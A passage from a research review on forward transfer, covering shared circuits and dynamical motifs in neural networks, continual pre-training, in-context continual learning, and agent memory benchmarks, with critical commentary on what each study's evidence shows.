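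In path patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs with different answers, copies one attention head's output from one run into the other, and lets the change reach only a chosen later component. If the answer shifts, the head affects the answer through that component. By working backwards from the answer in this way, the researcher finds a circuit, the set of components that carry out the task.

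In the name task, some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then steer later "mover" heads away from "Tom", so the mover heads copy the remaining name. In the colour task, the repeated word is the object in the question, and it helps the mover heads find the colour to copy. The two circuits contained 32 different heads in total, and 25 of these (78%) were in both.

For comparison, only 4 of the 18 components for predicting a plausible end year for an event also belonged to the colour circuit, as did 4 of the 16 for naming a country's capital. All four of the components shared with the capital task were mover heads, so two tasks can share the last step, copying out an answer, without sharing the reasoning that leads to it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its own experiments, where both tasks require yes-or-no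 answers. It also notes that evidence for or against reuse in one setting doesn't establish whether reuse occurs in another.

GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. It nearly always chose one of the three listed colours but often picked a wrong one, because the inhibition heads weren't attending selectively to the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues intervened on three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Forcing all four to attend to the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7%.

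The higher accuracy is not very informative by itself, since the researchers had supplied those heads with information about which colours were wrong. The mover heads further along in the network are better evidence. The researchers had left them alone, yet they attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. The connection between inhibition heads and movers therefore works on both tasks, even though the model doesn't use it properly for colours.

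Comparing individual heads can also miss shared computation. In two larger models, Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer for each task. The lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, yet many of the heads on each list were movers. A large model can have several heads that do the same job and use different ones for different tasks, so two ablation maps may look unrelated even if the model uses the same method for both tasks.

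Because the model had finished training, none of this measures forward transfer. The shared heads may have developed for one task and later helped with the other, or they may have developed for both at once.

### Reuse in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks make it easier to see a computation as a whole. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained such networks on 15 tasks from neuroscience. In a typical task, the network receives a direction on a circle and must remember it, then respond in that direction or the opposite one. A separate "rule" input specifies the current task.

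Networks that must remember a direction form a ring of stable states, one for each direction. The network's activity settles at a point on the ring and stays there after the signal ends. Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable patterns of activity dynamical motifs. To see whether two tasks shared a motif, they changed the rule input gradually from one task to the other. In many cases the ring, or another motif, moved smoothly without disappearing, which suggests that both tasks used the same motif. A disappearance would have been less conclusive, because some other path between the two rule inputs might have preserved the motif.

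Silencing groups of units gave results much like a head-ablation map. For example, silencing one group affected only the tasks with a delayed response. Networks nearly ten times larger and without noise still shared motifs, so a lack of space didn't cause the sharing.

Driscoll and colleagues also varied what a network could reuse when learning a new task. They first trained each network on one of four sets of tasks, then froze all its existing weights and trained only the new task's rule input, which has one weight per unit. The new task was to remember a direction and then respond in the opposite one.

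| Earlier training | Learning the new task |
|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Fast |
| Two tasks that together require remembering and responding in the opposite direction | About as fast |
| Two tasks that require remembering but not responding in the opposite direction | Slower and more variable |
| None | Slow or unsuccessful |

The most important comparison is between the middle two rows. Both groups had learned two tasks, but only one had learned all the parts that the new task needed. Networks that lacked a part could sometimes still build it through the rule input, and they reused the old memory ring when they did. The comparison is strong evidence that having a particular motif speeds up later learning. However, freezing the weights favoured reuse, because the network couldn't change its own connections to solve the task in another way. Networks trained with this method generally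 did worse on tasks that needed unusual motifs than networks that could train all their weights.

A network can also have reuse built into its design. The model by Shan, Minni and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, has two parts. The "what" part divides each task into stages, such as waiting, seeing a signal and responding, and estimates which stage the network is in. The "how" part is a recurrent network with a separate set of weights for each stage. Its recurrent weights at any moment are

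$$W=\sum_z p(z)\,U_zV_z^\top$$

where $p(z)$ is the estimated probability of stage *z* and $U_zV_z^\top$ are that stage's weights. If the model is 90% sure that it is seeing a signal and 10% sure that it is waiting, it mixes the two sets in those proportions. When a new task contains a familiar stage, the model automatically uses the weights it already has for it.

Forward transfer was positive between nearly all pairs of the six tasks, but the two memory tasks benefited reliably only from each other. When they followed other tasks, their error fell quickly at first but sometimes settled slightly above the level reached by training from scratch. Shan and colleagues point out that the memory tasks share fewer stages with the other tasks. Another possible cause is that the "what" part can't distinguish waiting from remembering, because the inputs and the required output are the same in both.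 The memory tasks would then start from weights trained only for waiting.

In another test, the model learned three tasks that together contained every stage of a fourth. Its recurrent network was then frozen, so the fourth task had to use the old weights. The model reached about 83% accuracy on that task after 40 trials, while three other methods, which could keep training the whole network, reached only 53% to 64% after 512 trials. But the model also had a separate part for recognizing familiar stages, which the other methods lacked, so the comparison measures the benefit of the whole design. It doesn't show that an ordinary network would find and reuse these stages by itself.

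### From overlap to cause

The experiments differ in how directly they link a shared computation to a gain in learning:

| Study | Order of training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Tasks together | Head overlap rises and falls with transfer |
| Merullo and colleagues | One finished model | The same heads affect both tasks, and some interact in the same way |
| Hu and colleagues | One after another | Heads important for the first task stay important for the second |
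| Shinnick and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues | One after another | Copying particular layers causes a gain |
| Driscoll and colleagues | One after another | Learning the needed motif first causes a gain |
| Shan and colleagues | One after another | A new task succeeds using only old recurrent weights |

When tasks are trained in sequence, overlap between the heads that matter for each one is weaker evidence than it may seem. The network starts the second task with the heads it already has, so the same heads may stay important only because training didn't push the network to use others. Starting with those heads could even make learning slower than training from scratch.

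Applying these methods to continual LEGO would require two ablation maps of each full-size network, one for the first vocabulary before the switch and one for the second at the end of its training. The first map can't be made later because accuracy on the first vocabulary is near zero after the switch. The small networks are less suitable because they have only one head per layer, so disabling it would remove all attention in that layer. If shared heads explain transfer, the two maps should be more similar in the BERT networks that transferred than in those that didn't.

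Copying heads into fresh models could then test whether the overlap matters. One fresh ALBERT would receive the heads that were most important for the first vocabulary, and another would receive the same number of unimportant heads. Both would then learn the second vocabulary. If only the important heads made learning faster, they would account for at least part of the transfer.

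## Forward transfer in language models and agents

A language model can draw on earlier tasks in three ways. Developers can train it further on those tasks, a user can include them in the prompt, or the model can read notes written during them. Prompts and notes don't change the weights, so in those cases forward transfer means the model does better on a new task with the extra text than without it.

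### Further training of the weights

Continual pre-training trains an existing language model on large amounts of new text. In *TFGN*, Ganguli (2026) trained models on prose, Python code, mathematics, biomedical text, Chinese and JavaScript, in that order, with a billion tokens of each, but stopped training the largest model, based on LLaMA 3.1 8B, after mathematics. TFGN adds weights meant to keep new training from damaging old abilities, but Ganguli doesn't disclose how they work.

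The study measures transfer by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If $M_{t,d}$ is the perplexity on domain *d* after training phase *t*, and *d* is trained in phase $\tau$, then

$$\text{FWT}_d=\frac{M_{1,d}-M_{\tau-1,d}}{M_{1,d}}$$

This is the proportional drop in perplexity between the end of the prose phase and just before training on *d*. For domains the model never trained on, the last phase replaces $\tau-1$. LLaMA's perplexity on JavaScript fell from 23.05 to 16.87, a score of 26.8%, and the whole drop came during the Python phase.

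The last column below applies the same formula to Ganguli's figures for a model trained without TFGN:

| Domain | LLaMA 3.1 8B, pre-trained, TFGN | GPT-2 Medium, pre-trained, TFGN | GPT-2 Medium, from scratch, TFGN | GPT-2 Medium, from scratch, plain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **JavaScript** | +26.8% | +28.6% | +62.0% | +75.5% |
| **Mathematics** | +2.4% | +9.4% | +16.9% | +32.6% |
| **Biomedical text** | −0.2% | −1.0% | +0.3% | +6.7% |
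| **Chinese** | −0.9% | −0.5% | +1.0% | −197.9% |

JavaScript, which shares much of its syntax with Python, benefited most in every model. Mathematics benefited less, and with TFGN the effect on biomedical text and Chinese was close to zero. GPT-2 Medium gained about half as much when it was already pre-trained, probably because it had less left to learn.

Plain training transferred more than TFGN to both JavaScript and mathematics, even though the plainly trained model had only about half as many weights. This conflicts with Ganguli's argument that TFGN protects old knowledge without giving up transfer. Plain training also learned the new domains much better, reaching a perplexity of 2.48 on JavaScript, compared with 12.1 with TFGN. But it caused more forgetting, doubling the perplexity on prose, which barely changed with TFGN. Chen and colleagues' survey of continual learning for language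 models describes the same trade-off for methods that give each task its own weights, which protect old tasks but can weaken transfer.

The −197.9% for Chinese shows how much this score depends on the phase just before the measurement. After the mathematics phase, the plainly trained model's perplexity on Chinese had fallen from 33 to 17, which would have given a score of +47%. The biomedical phase then raised the perplexity to 98. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a systematic study by Yıldız and colleagues also found that the order of the domains and the size of the shifts between them affect forward transfer.

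Ganguli's measure is a zero-shot score, so it doesn't show whether training on Python helps a model learn JavaScript faster. To test that, Ganguli would need to train another model on prose and then directly on JavaScript, without Python in between.

Research on later stages of training is mostly about forgetting. Hou and colleagues report that models forget less when they learn by reinforcement from their own answers than when they imitate a fixed set of examples, which tends to change their original behaviour more. Forgetting less leaves more earlier learning available for the next task, but the result doesn't show that the next task benefits.

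Published forward transfer scores for robot models are hard to interpret. Wizwand's *Continual Learning on Real-World*, a list of benchmark results, gives a score of 80 to LifeLong-RFT, which uses reinforcement learning. Three models trained on demonstrations, π0, NORA-Long and OpenVLA, scored 58.8, 56.3 and 46.3. The list uses the same three score names as LIBERO, a common robot benchmark that defines forward transfer as the average success rate while the robot learns a task. If the list follows that definition, its scores don't subtract how well the model would do learning the task from scratch, so a model that learns quickly could score 80 without any help from earlier tasks.

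### Earlier tasks in the prompt

A language model can often do a new task after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. In *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, Li, Ding and Hu (2026) worked out what happens when the prompt also contains examples of earlier tasks.

In their theory, each task *s* has its own list of *d* weights $w_s$, and the right answer for an input *x* is $x\cdot w_s$. The prompt contains *M* examples of each task. The model is a single layer of linear attention, which lacks the softmax. Each token can read only what comes before it. When *M* is large and the model was trained on long prompts, its prediction for task *t* is approximately

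$$\hat y\approx x\cdot\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}w_s$$

The model therefore outputs the average of all the tasks so far and cannot leave out the ones that don't apply.

The expected error has three parts. One is the error that even the best linear rule would make, which is zero here because the answers contain no noise. Another is variance, which comes from having a limited number of examples. The last is bias, which comes from averaging in tasks that differ from the current one. If the inputs are independent with variance 1 and every weight list has length 1, then

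$$\text{error}\approx\underbrace{\frac{(d+1)M}{t(M+1)^2}}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\Bigl\|\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}w_s-w_t\Bigr\|^2}_{\text{bias}}$$

With one earlier task, the variance is half what it would be without it, because the prompt contains twice as many examples. The bias is (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the cosine between the two tasks' weights. For *d* = 20, the errors are:

| Examples per task | New task alone | After a task with cosine .9 | After a task with cosine .5 |
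|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | .21 | .15 | .35 |
| 1,000 | .02 | .06 | .26 |

A very similar earlier task helps when there are few examples but hurts when there are many. Here the old task makes up half of the average regardless of the number of examples, whereas in the linear model of weight training, enough new data removed the influence of a bad start.

Li and colleagues also analyse interference, which is how much the answer to an old task's question changes once later tasks are in the prompt. With two tasks, the model starts with the first task's weights and ends with the average of both tasks' weights, so the squared change in its answers is again about (1 − *c*)/2. More examples reduce the random part of the interference but not this part. For two tasks, the paper's formula implies that greater similarity causes less forgetting, since interference almost disappears when the tasks are identical,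 although Li and colleagues claim in their discussion that similar later tasks cause more.

The proofs don't cover the models people use, which have softmax attention and many layers. Softmax lets an attention head focus on the relevant examples, and multiple layers can together distinguish tasks. Still, when Li and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers on comparable problems, similar earlier tasks reduced the error and dissimilar ones increased it, as the proofs' main prediction implies.

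They also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on real text. The prompt contained examples of judging whether a review was positive or negative, followed by examples of sorting news into four topics. These are the accuracies on the news task:

| Examples per task | News task alone | After the review task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .736 | .580 | −.156 |
| 3 | .702 | .630 | −.072 |
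| 5 | .716 | .670 | −.046 |
| 19 | .668 | .684 | +.016 |

The earlier task greatly reduced accuracy when there was only one example of each, but this harm disappeared by 19. Li and colleagues see this as support for their theory, but a model that averaged two unrelated tasks would keep its bias. Qwen seems to have become better at telling the tasks apart. The small gain at 19 examples is also weak evidence of positive transfer, because accuracy on the news task alone had fallen by then, and .684 is still below the .736 that the model reached with a single news example and no reviews.

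When the prompt ended with another review to judge, accuracy with one example per task fell from .934 before the news examples to .472 after them, slightly below the .5 that guessing would give. The review example was still in the prompt, so the model had lost no information about the task.

### Notes that a model can read

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. It can write down what it learned from one task and search those notes during the next. An early example is *CLIN* (2023), which did simulated science tasks such as growing a plant. Its notes raised its score on new kinds of task by 13 points on the first attempt, and updating the notes during further attempts added another 7.

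In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested whether notes written by one model help another. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they used. An agent handled 97 banking requests from a simulated customer and could search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, it was told whether it had succeeded and, if not, the correct sequence of actions. It then wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that".

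Each agent went through all 97 tasks four times, adding to its notes as it went. In a separate test, it could only read the finished notes of the other model. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Model | No notes | Own notes, all rounds | Own notes, fourth round | Other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | .064 | .170 | .237 | .289 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | .248 | .397 | .495 | .314 |

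Claude and Mistral each did better with the other's notes than with none. Claude gained .066 (95% confidence interval .018 to .119) from rules written by Mistral, a much weaker model. Mistral did better with Claude's notes than with its own, though the gap is smaller if its own notes are judged only on the fourth round, when they were nearly complete.

These results show transfer between models but not between tasks, because the notes came from the same 97 tasks used in the test. Tablan and colleagues argue that the rules are more than stored answers, since the simulated customer behaves differently each time and a different model can apply them. But the agent wrote many of these rules after seeing the correct actions and had to copy the important values exactly, so when a task is repeated, such a rule comes close to giving the agent the answer.

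The first round is a better test of forward transfer. By the end of it, an agent starting a task for the first time could read notes from most of the other tasks. Mistral solved 9 tasks in that round, compared with 6 without notes, and Claude solved 26, compared with 22. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task depends on its own rule, which would leave little to transfer.

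Notes from other tasks can also hurt performance. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a series of code repairs from several recurring families. When the agent kept all its notes in one shared store, lessons from one family hurt its work on others. Letting it read only the current family's notes raised its average performance from .713 to .816, even though the notes themselves were the same. In 27 further series with varied task orders, the shared store scored .008 lower than never adding notes, while separate stores scored .055 higher than that baseline. As with selective replay, much of the benefit came from choosing the right source.

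The best memory system also depends on the model. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models with several memory systems. Every system beat having no memory, but adding a separate system to an agent that already had built-in notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

### Continual Learning Bench and AgentCL

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six long tasks in which earlier problems reveal something useful for later ones. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for some other products. The agent can make up to 15 queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it doesn't use. Halfway through, the tables and columns change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

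Each system does every task in two ways, once keeping what it has learned and once starting fresh on every problem. If $r_{\text{keep}}$ and $r_{\text{fresh}}$ are the average rewards and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average, then

$$\text{gain}=\frac{r_{\text{keep}}-r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max}-r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

This has the same form as the area score from *Continual World*. If a system scores .40 from a fresh start and .55 with its experience, out of a possible 1, its gain is 25%.

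The table compares the paper's results with the leaderboard that Snorkel AI, one of the organizations behind the benchmark, showed in late November 2026:

| How the system keeps experience | Model | Gain, paper | Gain, leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| Claude Code, which shortens long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% |
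| Mem0, which retrieves relevant notes | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% |
| Whole history in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% |
| Whole history in the prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| ACE, which maintains a list of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% |

The best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did work better than ACE, and better than the notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad had the higher gain, at 9.4% against 6.2% in the paper and 8.1% against 3.6% on the leaderboard. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as the whole history in the paper and better on the leaderboard. The paper's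 figures for those two GPT-5.4 systems are uncertain by 6 to 9 points either way, which is too much to rank them.

The benchmark also separates gains on the first problem after a change, such as a new database layout, from gains on later problems. The first problem is the closer test of forward transfer, because the agent has had no feedback yet under the new conditions. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its whole history gained almost nothing on this first problem, and their overall gains came from practice under unchanged conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad kept the most useful knowledge across changes, although it adapted less well afterwards.

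A gain can also come from remembering facts. In a task about radio signals, the agent must list all known transmitters, including any that are currently silent. An agent with no memory of earlier signals cannot know about the silent ones, so even a plain list of past signals would produce a gain. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoAgentBench* that existing tests don't isolate the reuse of procedures, such as ways of searching or debugging, and designed their benchmark to do so.

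*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls what can be reused by building sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which a later task needs a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working from an earlier one. It compares these with ordinary sequences, where earlier work may not be useful, and measures how much a system gains from earlier tasks.

The controlled sequences showed clearer differences in how well agents learned from experience than the ordinary sequences, which barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made performance worse. So an agent may reuse its experience well when a benchmark guarantees that the experience is relevant, but still gain little from it on an arbitrary series of tasks.

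Researchers also need the right comparisons to attribute a gain to memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparing a memory system with the same model under four conditions: without memory, with the full history, with a fixed set of documents, and with the same amount of computation. A system that beats only the model without memory may simply benefit from more text or computation.

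### Newer models

In late November 2026, the newest models on the Continual Learning Bench leaderboard were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, although Snorkel AI's other leaderboards already listed Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The benchmark's results may therefore understate what current models can do.

There is little public evidence about later models. Epoch AI, a research group, had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* up to 30 times, and encouraged them to take notes. Their scores did not improve and stayed far below an expert human's. This experiment tests learning within one task, which should be easier than transfer to a different one. Epoch AI has since tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on the game, but in September 2026 it stopped publishing charts of how models learn from repeated play.

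Newer models may make better use of notes. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the same memory helped this model three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8, according to monkfrom.earth's blog post *Claude Fable 5*.

### Which computation the models reuse

None of these studies shows which internal computation a model reuses. The closest evidence is in the TFGN study, where Ganguli compared the gradients from different domains. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular, but in the LLaMA model, the cosine between the Python and JavaScript gradients reached .705 in absolute value. This pair had both the most transfer and the largest gradient overlap. However, Ganguli doesn't report the cosine's sign, so the overlap could be helpful or harmful. The study also doesn't identify any attention head or procedure that the two languages share.

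For tasks in a prompt, researchers could block attention to the earlier examples. In the Qwen experiment, they could stop the final news question from attending to the reviews. If accuracy recovered, the harm would come from the question attending directly to the reviews. If it didn't, the reviews might still be affecting the answer through the news examples, which come after the reviews and can attend to them.

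Notes are easier to test because people can read and delete them. Researchers can remove one note and repeat the task to see whether it mattered, but this doesn't show how the model used it. For that, they could trace which attention heads carry information from the note to the answer, then check whether the same heads matter when a different task uses the same note. They would need access to the model's weights, which are public for Mistral Large but not for Claude.
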